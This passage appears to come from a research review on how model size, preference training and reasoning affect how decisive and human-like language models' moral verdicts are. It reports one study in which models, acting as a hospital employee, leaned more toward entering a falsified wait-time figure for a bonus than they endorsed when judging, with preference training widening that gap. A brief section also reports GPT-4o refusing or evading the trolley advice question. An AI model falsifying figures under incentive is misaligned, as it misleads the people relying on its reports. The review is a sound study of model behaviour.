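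GPT-4 was among the closest models to people in that study, with distances of 0.6 to 0.8, but its preferences were much more one-sided than theirs. Its AMCEs for sparing more characters and for sparing people over pets were above 0.9, so it made these choices at least 95% of the time. A fall in distance therefore doesn't show whether a model has become more decisive, because a small model that answers at random could move closer to people by forming firm preferences, while GPT-4 could do so by softening its own.

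### Adding noise to the models

Kwon and colleagues measured both properties in their 32 open models. They calculated confidence as the squared difference between the probabilities of the two options, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for certainty. Most Gemma models were confident and most Llama models were not, almost regardless of the scenario. Confidence varied more between models than between the nine moral factors. People's confidence depends more on the factor involved. They strongly prefer to save more lives but are quite unsure whether a car should swerve or stay on course.

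This matters for any comparison across sizes. Confidence would seem to fall with size in a sample of large Llama models and small Gemma models, and to rise if the sizes were swapped.

Kwon and colleagues then tested the effect of making the models noisier. They used *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal connections and which developers normally use only in training. They applied it while the models were answering, to the attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. With 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences. Llama 3.1 70B's distance from those preferences fell from 0.703 to 0.550, and only one other model ended up closer.

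Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to human moral judgment, but their entropy results make this doubtful. If dropout had made the models less sure about individual dilemmas, conditional entropy (the average entropy per scenario) should have increased, but it barely changed. Instead, mutual information (the extent to which the answer depends on the scenario) increased, and total entropy increased with it.

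An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers "Case 1" with a probability of 0.9 in every scenario. Its conditional entropy is 0.47 bits and its mutual information is 0. Now suppose that, with dropout, it gives "Case 1" a probability of 0.9 in half the scenarios and 0.1 in the other half, depending on who would die. Its conditional entropy is still 0.47 bits, but its mutual information is now 0.53 bits. The model is as decisive as before but no longer favours one label. If it now responds to the right features, its AMCEs will move towards the human ones.

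It is unclear whether the real models changed in this way. Models with larger increases in mutual information also tended to have larger improvements in distance, but this is only a correlation. Averages could also hide that some models became more decisive while others became less so. In addition, the entropies come from the probability of the first answer token in scenarios that varied one factor at a time, whereas the distances come from generated answers to scenarios that mixed the factors. So dropout might have reduced decisiveness in the mixed scenarios, where the team did not measure it.

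The improvement may also have a more mundane explanation. Eighteen of the 32 models started with a distance above 1.2, further from people than a coin flip would be, so almost anything that weakened their preferences would have helped. Without dropout, Qwen3 8B tended to favour saving fewer people, so it hardly needed to become less overconfident to improve. This can't fully explain the improvement in Llama 3.1 70B, which would have got worse if its preferences had disappeared altogether. Partly weakening exaggerated preferences could have helped it, and that would be the best case for the overconfidence explanation.

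The experiment shows that noise can bring a model's overall pattern of choices closer to the human average. It doesn't show that the models were too confident about particular dilemmas, or that they would give better moral advice if they were less decisive.

### Comparing sizes within one family

Models from the same family and generation usually share an architecture and much of their training, so comparing them is the best available way to isolate the effect of size. The distances Kwon and colleagues report without dropout allow ten such comparisons, including two generations of Microsoft's Phi and one of the Large Model Systems Organization's Vicuna.

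| Generation | Distance from human preferences, by size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.89 (8B), 0.69 (70B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.57 (8B), 0.70 (70B) |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.17 (1B), 1.53 (3B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.59 (0.5B), 1.19 (1.5B), 1.66 (3B), 1.34 (7B), 0.96 (14B), 0.94 (32B) |
| Qwen3 | 1.58 (0.6B), 1.81 (1.7B), 1.92 (4B), 1.80 (8B), 1.38 (14B), 1.30 (32B) |
| Gemma 2 | 1.91 (2B), 1.85 (9B), 1.42 (27B) |
| Gemma 3 | 1.35 (4B), 1.05 (12B), 1.31 (27B) |
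| Phi-3.5 | 1.42 (mini), 1.06 (larger version) |
| Phi-4 | 1.30 (mini), 0.99 (larger version) |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 1.18 (7B), 1.20 (13B) |

In eight of the ten generations, the largest model is closer to human preferences than the smallest. The exceptions are Llama 3.2, where the 3-billion-parameter model is clearly further away than the 1-billion one, and Vicuna 1.5, where the two sizes are almost level. The changes between neighbouring sizes are also irregular. In Qwen3, the distance rises up to 4 billion parameters and then falls, and the middle Gemma 3 model is the closest of the three. Changes between generations can have a larger effect than size. Llama 3 8B has a distance of 0.89, but Llama 3.1 8B, with the same number of parameters, has 1.57. The trend towards human preferences is fairly solid over a large range of sizes, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of doubling a given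 model's size. Much of the evidence for it also comes from the models of a few developers, such as Meta, Alibaba and Google.

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how size affects closeness and firmness separately. The researchers asked 15 models how much they agreed with nine statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire psychologists use to study moral attitudes. Five statements concern impartial beneficence, such as whether it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do a lot of good for others. Four concern instrumental harm, such as whether innocent people must sometimes die to save more lives. The models reasoned first and then answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Each statement appeared in six versions, some with the scale reversed, and the researchers collected ten answers to each.

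Larger models generally scored closer to ordinary people on impartial beneficence, where people averaged 3.65. Llama 3's average fell from 5.49 at 8 billion parameters to 4.01 at 70 billion, and that of 01.AI's Yi fell from 5.37 at 6 billion to 4.63 at 34 billion. But on instrumental harm, where people averaged 3.31, several of the larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, averaged about 2, a much stronger rejection.

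The spread of the answers did not change consistently with size. The standard deviation fell with size for Llama 3 on both sets of statements, but rose for Yi, from 1.46 to 1.66 on beneficence and from 1.50 to 2.28 on harm. Yi 34B's answers on harm were so scattered that the researchers discarded their average as uninformative. They did this for 5 of their 30 measurements, using a cut-off chosen by eye. Another of the five was for Falcon 40B on beneficence, where the smaller Falcon 7B had passed. These standard deviations don't suggest that larger models are always steadier, but they are an imperfect measure of decisiveness, because a model that firmly agrees with one statement and firmly disagrees with another will also have a large one.

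Explanations may change even less with size than verdicts do. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored the moral explanations of 13 models on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning. Size correlated moderately with the score (0.52), but every model, including the smallest at 8 billion parameters, averaged between 5 and 6.

There is little same-family evidence on whether larger models are more decisive on ambiguous dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer report that larger and newer models gave more polarised answers in both the Llama and Qwen families. Llama 3.1 70B was near an even split on 5.6% of the dilemmas, compared with about 19% for the three smaller Llama models, a figure calculated from the reported averages. However, one of those three is the much older Llama 2 7B, so part of the gap is due to age. The only Qwen models of the same generation were Qwen3 4B and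 8B, and their rates of near-even splits were within about two percentage points of each other. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B are the only pair in the study that differ greatly in size but little in age or training data.

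## What preference training does to moral verdicts

The models with the firmest verdicts in these surveys, such as the closed models that agreed with each other in MoralChoice, were usually large and preference-trained. Sauter and Schirmer also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models were the most decisive of the newer ones. They think preference training is the likely cause, because it penalises non-committal replies. This is a guess, since they didn't compare the same model before and after training. But preference training can make verdicts firmer even if no rater objects to hedging, because of what it maximises.

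### How a slight lean becomes a firm verdict

Suppose the text in a model's pretraining data favours refusing the dying mother's request 55% of the time and helping her 45% of the time. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. If the model gives refusal a probability p, its average penalty is

−0.55 log p − 0.45 log (1 − p)

The model's loss is lowest at p = 0.55, which matches the split in the text, so a firmer verdict would score worse.

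Preference training aims for a high average reward instead. To stop the model drifting too far from the starting model, developers often subtract a penalty. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities, multiplied by a number β that the developers choose. For a question with two answers, training maximises

p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂ − β [p log (p/p₀) + (1 − p) log ((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

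where p₀ is the starting probability of refusing, p is the new one, and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for refusing and helping. Setting the slope to zero gives

log (p/(1 − p)) = log (p₀/(1 − p₀)) + (r₁ − r₂)/β

Training adds the reward gap, divided by β, to the log odds of refusing. With any number of answers, each new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the same formula, although their β is the inverse of the one here. They point out that as the penalty weakens, even small reward gaps push the probability of every answer except the one with the highest reward towards zero.

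Suppose a model initially refuses 55% of the time, and refusing earns 0.2 more reward than helping. If β is 0.05, training raises the log odds of refusing by 0.2/0.05 = 4, which multiplies the odds by about 55. The model then refuses 98.5% of the time.

| β | Refuse–help split after training | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55–45 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 60–40 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 77–23 | 0.78 |
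| 0.1 | 90–10 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 98.5–1.5 | 0.11 |

A reward gap of 0.2 can come from very mild preferences. In a common method, the model that predicts raters' choices sets the reward gap equal to the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. A gap of 0.2 then means that 55% of raters prefer refusing. Pretraining would have reproduced this 55–45 split, but preference training turns it into a nearly unanimous verdict, even if no rater felt strongly about it. If 55% of raters had preferred helping instead, the model would have ended up helping about 98% of the time.

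The 98.5% shows that training can make a verdict much firmer without giving the model any new considerations about the case. It is not a forecast for any actual model, because the formula describes where ideal training would end up on each question separately. Real training usually stops earlier, rewards whole replies instead of bare verdicts, and changes the answers to questions it never included.

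### Training models towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested this kind of pressure directly. They used everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each expressing one side of a cultural value conflict, such as individualism against collectivism. For each of six such conflicts, they trained a separate copy of each model towards each side, making twelve runs per model. The models were GPT-4.1 mini and versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4.

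Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give a chosen answer. Models trained this way favoured the trained side on nearly all new questions long before finishing one pass through the training set, even when the starting model leaned the other way. The shift carried over to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training, and to answers in the models' own words. Preference training also moved models towards the trained side, whether it used a separate reward model or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model straight from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

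The researchers averaged each option's probability over both orders of the options, then counted which option had the higher probability on each question. A question on which the model favoured the trained side by 51–49 counted the same as one on which it did so by 99–1. The results therefore show that the models came to favour the trained side on almost every question, but not how strongly they favoured it on any one question.

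Training also made the models worse at answering from the opposing value when the researchers asked them to, and they increasingly gave the trained answer instead. Refusal to follow the instruction explained only a small share of these failures. In most cases, the models also failed to identify which answer expressed which value. If they had become firmer because they understood the conflict better, they should have improved at this. Extra training on identification questions alone restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the models' usual verdicts, so how firmly a model holds a verdict and how well it understands the alternatives can change separately.

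De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found a similar separation with moral dilemmas. They started with a small version of Google's Gemma 4 that could already follow instructions. The model wrote competing arguments about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, using assigned ethical theories, and then judged the arguments in pairs. Its judgments of argument quality supplied the reward in place of human ratings.

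After this training, swapping the order of the options reversed 6.6% of the model's verdicts on MoralChoice's ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. The share of hedged replies to people seeking everyday advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2% by the model's own scoring. When a larger model scored the same replies, the drop was smaller, at 10.6 percentage points. But the model sided with the person telling the story about as often as before, and its accuracy at picking the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

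The drop in reversals may reflect higher consistency, higher decisiveness or both. The model answered at a temperature of 0.7, so some verdicts would have changed by chance. A model that refuses 90% of the time, whatever the order of the options, would still contradict itself in 18% of pairs if it answered once in each order. The researchers did not report entropy, which would have helped to separate consistency from decisiveness.

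The reward seems to have selected for words such as "must" and "should". They became much more common in the arguments, and the model's judging favoured them more than any other feature of style the researchers tracked. Four worked examples in the prompt, without training, reduced reversals more than training did, to 2.1%. However, the model then called 32 of 587 clear cases irresolvable, compared with 5 without the examples. Still, the original model could evidently give much more consistent verdicts without learning anything new about ethics from training.

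### The same model at different stages

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, comparing *base models*, which have only been through pretraining, with their finished versions. The researchers studied the models' internal activity instead of their verdicts, using seven pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), they found a direction in the model's internal space by averaging the activity produced by scenarios about that concern and subtracting the average for other scenarios. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a concern scored higher along its direction.

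Yu and colleagues conclude that this structure emerges in pretraining and matches human judgments, and that later training selectively alters it. Pushing a model's activity along one of the directions also changed its moral answers predictably, so the directions help produce those answers. These results fit the idea that preference training mostly reweights moral distinctions a model already draws. They do not show that reweighting is all it does, since some of the structure changed. The study also did not measure how decisive the models were.

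In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried to separate a change in a model's lean from general sharpening. The study used OLMo 3 7B, a model that the research institute Ai2 has published in versions from several stages of training. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait was 38 minutes. If the figure is below 30, the hospital gets a bonus that pays for Dana's job. Acting as Dana, the model chose whether to enter the true figure, enter 29 minutes or ask for an extension. In a separate conversation, it judged which option was right for Dana. Each scenario also had a version without the incentive.

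Even without the incentive, the model gave the rule-breaking option more probability when acting than when judging. Across 586 scenarios, this gap was 2.1 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, 3.3 after DPO and 3.9 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. A model with more extreme probabilities tends to have larger gaps, so Reblitz-Richardson divided each gap by a measure of how spread out that version's outputs were. The increase from DPO remained, but the increase from the last stage was no longer clearly different from zero, as would be expected if that stage had only made the probabilities more extreme. DPO also widened the gap in Tulu 3, another Ai2 model, by 1.7 points.

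Preference training therefore slightly changed what the model favoured when acting here, rather than only sharpening its existing leanings. The change was towards breaking the rule, so it is hardly a sign of moral insight. The study reports the direction of the model's choices, but not how decisive it was on ambiguous dilemmas.

The base version of OLMo was harder to compare. Base models don't use the chat format that finished models do, so Reblitz-Richardson had to present the scenarios as plain text to be continued. Changing the format can change the result. For the version after supervised fine-tuning, the gap without an incentive was 3.3 points in the chat format and −1.9 points as plain text, on the same 310 scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the base model's figures as descriptive only. The same problem would affect a comparison of entropy. A base model's split answers might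 reflect uncertainty about the dilemma, or they might occur because either answer could plausibly continue the text.

Comparing two finished models avoids this problem. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a version of Ai2's Tulu 3 started from the same pretrained parameters. In Meta's model, the incentive widened the gap between acting and judging by 2.8 points, while in Tulu 3 it had no detectable effect. Pretraining can't explain the difference, but Meta's and Ai2's later training differed in too many ways to identify which part does.

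*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) also compares finished models, using instruction-following and reasoning versions of OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Each model answered three questions about a crime committed by, for example, a stranger or a sibling: whether it is right to report it, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. Across the four models, the share of cases in which the model answered that it would report the crime ranged from 53% to 99%. Both the type of training and the size of the model seemed to matter, but with no uniform pattern. These shares again measure the direction of the models' answers rather than their decisiveness.

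None of these studies measured the entropy of one model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas before and after preference training, which would be the most direct test of whether the sharpening in the formula happens to moral verdicts in practice. For now, the case that it does rests on the mathematics, on experiments that measured related properties, and on surveys that found preference-trained models highly decisive but could not isolate the cause.

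### What developers ask for

Developers also train models to avoid taking sides on contested questions. According to an analysis by the law and policy publication Lawfare, Anthropic's constitution for Claude prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, meaning that Claude should present balanced perspectives instead of arguing for one. Lawfare interprets this as a form of political liberalism, which looks for principles that people with different worldviews could share. On that interpretation, a balanced answer from Claude itself expresses a value and doesn't necessarily mean that the model is uncertain about the question.

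OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the principles in the February 2025 version, which include assuming an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and expressing uncertainty. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list clearer rules on false premises, a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and some unspecified small edits. They mention no change to the principles on contested questions.

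Guidance like this can affect training. When OpenAI published the February 2025 version, it reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models followed the document significantly better than its best system from May 2024 did. It attributed most of the improvement to better alignment.

Preference training can make a model hedge in conversation and still give firm verdicts when a survey forces a choice, because the pressure to hedge and the pressure towards firm verdicts can act on different answers. Suppose a model starts with three possible replies to the question about the mother: refusing (44%), helping (36%) and laying out both sides (20%). Raters give refusing 0.2 more reward than helping, and the balanced reply 0.5 more than helping. With β at 0.05, the trained model lays out both sides more than 99% of the time in conversation. If a survey then rules out the balanced reply,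 and the model divides its answers between the other two in proportion to their probabilities, it refuses 98.5% of the time.

Written principles don't determine which side that will be. Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, gave six chat models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to eat a disliked dish that a friend had worked hard to cook. They labelled each option with the values it served and compared the models' choices with their developers' principles. OpenAI's guidance at the time told models to protect people's privacy, but GPT-4 Turbo leaned slightly towards transparency in the dilemmas where the two conflicted. There were few such dilemmas, so this is weak evidence about privacy in particular. The study also used settings that make a model return its most probable answer, so it shows only which way each model leans.

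Developers could control the spread of verdicts more directly. Dierking and colleagues propose that developers specify how often each perspective should appear on questions where several deserve expression. Training then maximises reward while keeping the model close to those proportions. In their experiments, this raised the reward on one value conflict and brought the mix of positions on another closer to the target. A developer who set a 50–50 target for assisted dying could get a model with close to 1 bit of entropy on that question, while one who rewarded refusal could get a model with almost none. The moral confidence a model expresses is therefore partly a design choice, and the difference between these two models would be weak evidence of which, if either, was less sure what is right.

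## What reasoning before answering does to moral verdicts

Reasoning training doesn't directly target moral verdicts, but it could still change them, because a model that has learned to reason at length will also reason at length about moral questions. The reasoning might settle a close case, or it might only add a justification for the verdict the model would have given anyway.

Researchers have used two methods to test whether reasoning before answering changes a model's moral verdicts. Some studies compare reasoning-trained models with other models, which may also differ in age, preference training and safety rules. Others compare one model's answers with its thinking mode on and off, which keeps the model's weights the same.

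Switching thinking mode off doesn't undo reasoning training. If the training made a model's verdicts firmer even when it answers at once, the verdicts would be firm in both modes, and comparing the modes would show no effect. Isolating the effect of training would require two copies of the same model, only one of them with reasoning training, each answering both directly and after writing out its reasoning. The main studies of moral verdicts only approximate this design. Some mix the comparison between models with the comparison between modes, as Takemoto's does when it estimates how reasoning affects distance from human preferences.

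### Reasoning models against other models

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to two moral dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* with two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, and two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model gave 100 answers to each of four wordings.

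Asked "Should I pull the lever?" in the trolley problem, GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and no 17%, and otherwise refused or gave no clear answer. Asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, it answered yes 99% of the time. Its apparent indecision was therefore mostly a reaction to being asked for advice. The reasoning models answered yes at least 86% of the time on every wording, and Himmelreich concludes that reasoning made answers to this dilemma more decisive rather than more utilitarian. GPT-4o mini, which had no reasoning training, also answered yes at least 88% of the time, but it did the same when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of yes and no, so its answers may reflect a bias toward the word yes rather than a moral verdict.

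On the footbridge problem, however, the reasoning model o3-mini was more divided than GPT-4o, so reasoning models aren't always more decisive. GPT-4o answered no at least 97% of the time on every wording. o3-mini answered yes 71% of the time when the prompt described the situation in full, and 53% when the question was about permissibility. Comparisons like these can also change quickly. GPT-4o's rate of yes answers to the original trolley question fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, even though the model version was the same.

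In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared models that are more closely related. They wrote 640 dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine, in which a vehicle's brakes fail and only one of two groups can be saved. They varied the age, gender, social status, fitness and number of the characters in each group. For groups of unequal size, they calculated a score that is 0 if a model always saves the smaller group and 1 if it always saves the larger one.

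This score, which is roughly the model's average probability of saving the larger group, also limits how undecided the model can be. If that average is u, the average entropy of the model's verdicts cannot exceed H(u), the entropy of a single choice with probability u. The average entropy equals H(u) only if the model's probability of saving the larger group is the same in every dilemma.

| Ordinary model → reasoning counterpart | Score | Highest possible average entropy (bits) |
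|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | 0.77 → 0.93 | 0.78 → 0.37 |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking off → on | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking off → on | 0.95 → 1.00 | 0.29 → about 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Llama 8B | 0.58 → 0.87 | 0.98 → 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → R1 Llama 70B | 0.74 → 0.99 | 0.83 → 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.33 → 0.24 |

R1 Llama 70B and Qwen 3 32B with thinking on must be highly decisive in these dilemmas. We can be less sure that reasoning made them decisive, because a lower maximum for entropy doesn't imply that the entropy itself fell. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.58 could come from nearly random choices, or from firm choices that depended on details such as which group included a doctor.

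The researchers told the ordinary models in the table to think step by step before deciding, so the table compares two kinds of written reasoning. The two R1 Llama models learned their style of reasoning by imitating DeepSeek R1's output, without reinforcement learning of their own. The shift isn't unique to reasoning models, since preference training with DPO also made four other models more likely to save the larger group. Many people would think the choice between one life and five is clear, so these scores provide little evidence about ambiguous dilemmas.

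The 2025 workshop paper *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* reports that models with and without reasoning favoured different options on taboo acts, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI. Reasoning-enabled models tended towards consequentialist choices, which aim at the best outcome, or towards rule-based ones, sometimes at the expense of autonomy and privacy. Models without reasoning were closer to human intuitions. Consequentialist and rule-based choices often conflict, so this isn't a shift in a single moral direction. A model can also change which option it favours without becoming more decisive.

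### One model with thinking on and off

Madur ran a more direct comparison, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. The 100 scenarios included trolley problems, harmless but taboo acts, and current controversies such as predictive policing. Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode, and the majority judgment counted as its verdict.

Thinking changed few verdicts. Claude and Gemini each reversed theirs in 1% of scenarios, GPT-5.5 in 6%, DeepSeek in 8% and Qwen3.5 in 9%. The models also named the ethical framework behind each verdict, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rights). These labels changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios, and Madur infers that reasoning relabels the rationale more often than it changes the verdict. But the models chose from six labels and only two verdicts, and the labels also varied more when the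 mode stayed the same. Across the three answers in a single mode, a model's verdict varied in at most 7 scenarios out of 100, and its label in 4 to 22.

Madur also measured how far the models agreed with each other, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when the models agree perfectly and around 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Over all the scenarios, alpha was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without thinking, it rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% interval for the change, −0.05 to 0.36, includes zero.

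Even this modest rise may partly reflect how Madur selected the 21 scenarios. A scenario counted as disputed only if at least one of the five models dissented without thinking, and this alone caps alpha without thinking at about 0.2. With thinking on, the models could all agree, so even random changes of verdict would tend to raise alpha. Random changes would tend to lower agreement on the other 79 scenarios, where the models had been unanimous without thinking, and four of these did lose their unanimity. Running the disputed scenarios again without thinking would show how much of the rise is due to the reasoning.

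Thinking also made some models' verdicts depend less on who was involved. Madur wrote ten sets of three scenarios that differed in personal details such as nationality or occupation. With thinking, the number of sets in which verdicts varied fell from three to one for DeepSeek, and from two to one each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. This isn't necessarily an improvement. In a set about a parent stealing food from a supermarket, DeepSeek without thinking excused an unemployed parent whose children had gone two days without food and a working-class parent whose pay was late, but not a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay, a distinction many people would make.

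The study collected only three answers per scenario in each mode, so it could detect reversals but not moderate changes in decisiveness. The average amount of reasoning varied about 80-fold between models, and Claude's was the smallest. Claude's verdicts may have stayed the same because more reasoning would not change them, or because Claude hardly reasoned. Gemini's "off" setting still allowed minimal thinking, so its 1% is equally hard to interpret.

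Madur includes the models' confidence ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, in the released data but doesn't analyse them. The few examples in the paper suggest that stated confidence is a poor guide to whether a case is disputed. All five models approved of pulling the lever in the trolley problem, with ratings from 3 to 5. In the footbridge case, Gemini approved of pushing with a rating of 5, and the other four disapproved with ratings of 4. Claude's rating was therefore higher on the disputed case (4) than on the unanimous one (3). The examples don't compare the two modes, so they don't show whether thinking raises stated confidence.

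Sauter and Schirmer repeated their experiment with reasoning turned on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 8B. Sixty answers per dilemma made this experiment better suited to measuring decisiveness. In the original dilemmas, the average probability of breaking the rule changed by less than two percentage points. But they reported only averages for this comparison, and averages can hide changes in decisiveness. If reasoning moved the probability from 60% to 90% in one dilemma and from 40% to 10% in another, the average would stay at 50% while the entropy of each verdict fell from 0.97 to 0.47 bits.

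The largest change was in how Qwen3 8B responded when the researchers spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule. This made the model 17.5 percentage points more likely to break the rule when it answered without reasoning, and 11.6 points more likely when it reasoned first. In the original dilemmas, reasoning increased rule-breaking by less than one point. That increase should have been larger if spelling out the benefits added less because the model had already considered them in its reasoning.

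*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about scarce medical treatment, both with and without reasoning before answering. In the main scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of unhealthy behaviour such as smoking or heavy drinking. The models rated how responsible this patient was and chose who should get the kidney, with "Decide Randomly" as a third option. In an earlier study of people, 68% gave the kidney to the patient without this history, but most of the models nearly always chose "Decide Randomly".

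Thinking raised the models' ratings of the patient's responsibility for the illness by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and for missing out on the transplant by 0.56 points. But the models were, if anything, less likely to act on these ratings, since thinking also raised the share of random allocations from 81.5% to 88.0%.

Two models account for most of the change in allocations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the kidney to the patient without the history in 32.8% of its answers without thinking and 1.7% with thinking. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five models favoured this patient in at most 5% of answers with or without thinking, so they had little room to change. The format mattered more than thinking did. In the main experiment, models answered many scenarios in one conversation. When the researchers instead asked each question in a fresh conversation, the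 share of random allocations across all tested models and settings fell from 83% to 64%.

DeepSeek's shift may not count as an increase in moral confidence. A model that always answers "Decide Randomly" is consistent about the procedure, but it favours neither patient. If it had to choose one of the two patients, the same judgment might produce answers split evenly between them.

### Whether the reasoning decides the verdict

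Written reasoning might settle a dilemma by weighing its considerations, or it might only supply a rationale for a verdict the model already favours. Samway and colleagues provide a useful baseline for telling these apart, because they also had ordinary models decide first and explain afterwards. Reasons written after a verdict cannot have produced it, since a language model writes its text in order.

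The average score for saving the larger group was 0.79 when the reasoning came first and 0.64 when the decision came first. This suggests that reasons written beforehand are not also mere rationales, since the order would then make little difference to the verdicts. Another model sorted the reasons into consequentialist ones, such as saving more lives, and deontological ones, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Consequentialist reasons outnumbered deontological ones by 5 percentage points in reasoning before the verdict and by 23 points in explanations after it, even though models favored the larger group less when they decided first.

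The reasons models gave also generally predicted their choices better when the reasoning came before the answer. Models that often cited the number of lives, for example, tended to save the larger group more often. These correlations are across models, though, so they don't show that a particular argument caused a particular verdict.

These results are hard to explain if reasoning only ever rationalises a verdict the model has already reached, but it may often do just that. In Madur's experiment, between 91% and 99% of verdicts stayed the same when thinking was turned on. This is consistent with rationalisation, but also with careful weighing, which should usually confirm the verdict in an easy case. Many of the cases may have been easy, since the five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios without thinking.

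Reading the models' reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Hosseini and colleagues examined five models' explanations of the kidney decision. When a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose randomly, its explanation acknowledged this responsibility and then set it aside on grounds of fairness 97% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence of a reasoned commitment to fairness. But a model that would have chosen randomly anyway could write the same explanation, and the keyword search they used to classify the explanations can't distinguish the two cases.

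Repeated sampling could be a better test. Suppose that, without reasoning first, a model refuses the dying mother's request 60% of the time. If it begins its reasoning by picking a side at random with those same odds and then argues for that side, it will still refuse in about 60% of runs, even though every run ends confidently. If the reasoning settles the case, most runs should reach the same verdict. A rise to 95% refusal would be ambiguous, because the reasoning might only have strengthened the model's initial tendency. A switch to 95% assistance would be much better evidence that the reasoning determined the verdict.

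### The quality and style of the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark that scores a model's moral reasoning instead of its verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote roughly 23,000 criteria for its 1,000 scenarios. The criteria include whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations and justifies trade-offs between them. A judge model checks which criteria the reasoning meets, and more important criteria count for more. Larger models did not reliably score higher, and results on mathematics, programming and science tests did not predict how well models did.

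To check the scoring, the benchmark's developers had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. By this standard, excellent reasoning can support either verdict, so improving a model's reasoning won't necessarily make it more decisive.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that such scores underrate the models, because a good answer to a dilemma doesn't have to mention every relevant consideration. They asked models to write the criteria, as the experts had done. Lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the experts had included, and lists from four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters covered 81% to 86%. In ordinary answers to the same dilemmas, the leading models scored 68 to 72 out of 100 and the small ones 54 to 58. The small models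 could list nearly as many considerations as the leading ones but used fewer of them in their answers. Size may contribute to this gap, but the leading models are also newer and had different training. Settling a dilemma would also require weighing the considerations, which is harder than listing them.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* raises a different doubt: models may have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way. The paper tests models on six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. The models' average score on Kohlberg's scale varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 to 5.61. Instructions to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no statistically significant difference. The paper concludes that the models apply one fixed style of argument to every problem.

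However, a model can reason in a stable style and still give different verdicts on different problems. In Himmelreich's experiment, GPT-4o almost always approved of pulling the lever when the question was about permissibility, and almost never approved of pushing someone off the footbridge. A finer classification also shows that the reasons vary. Every model Samway and colleagues tested gave a larger share of consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, and this gap was larger in models that did better on a broad test of knowledge.

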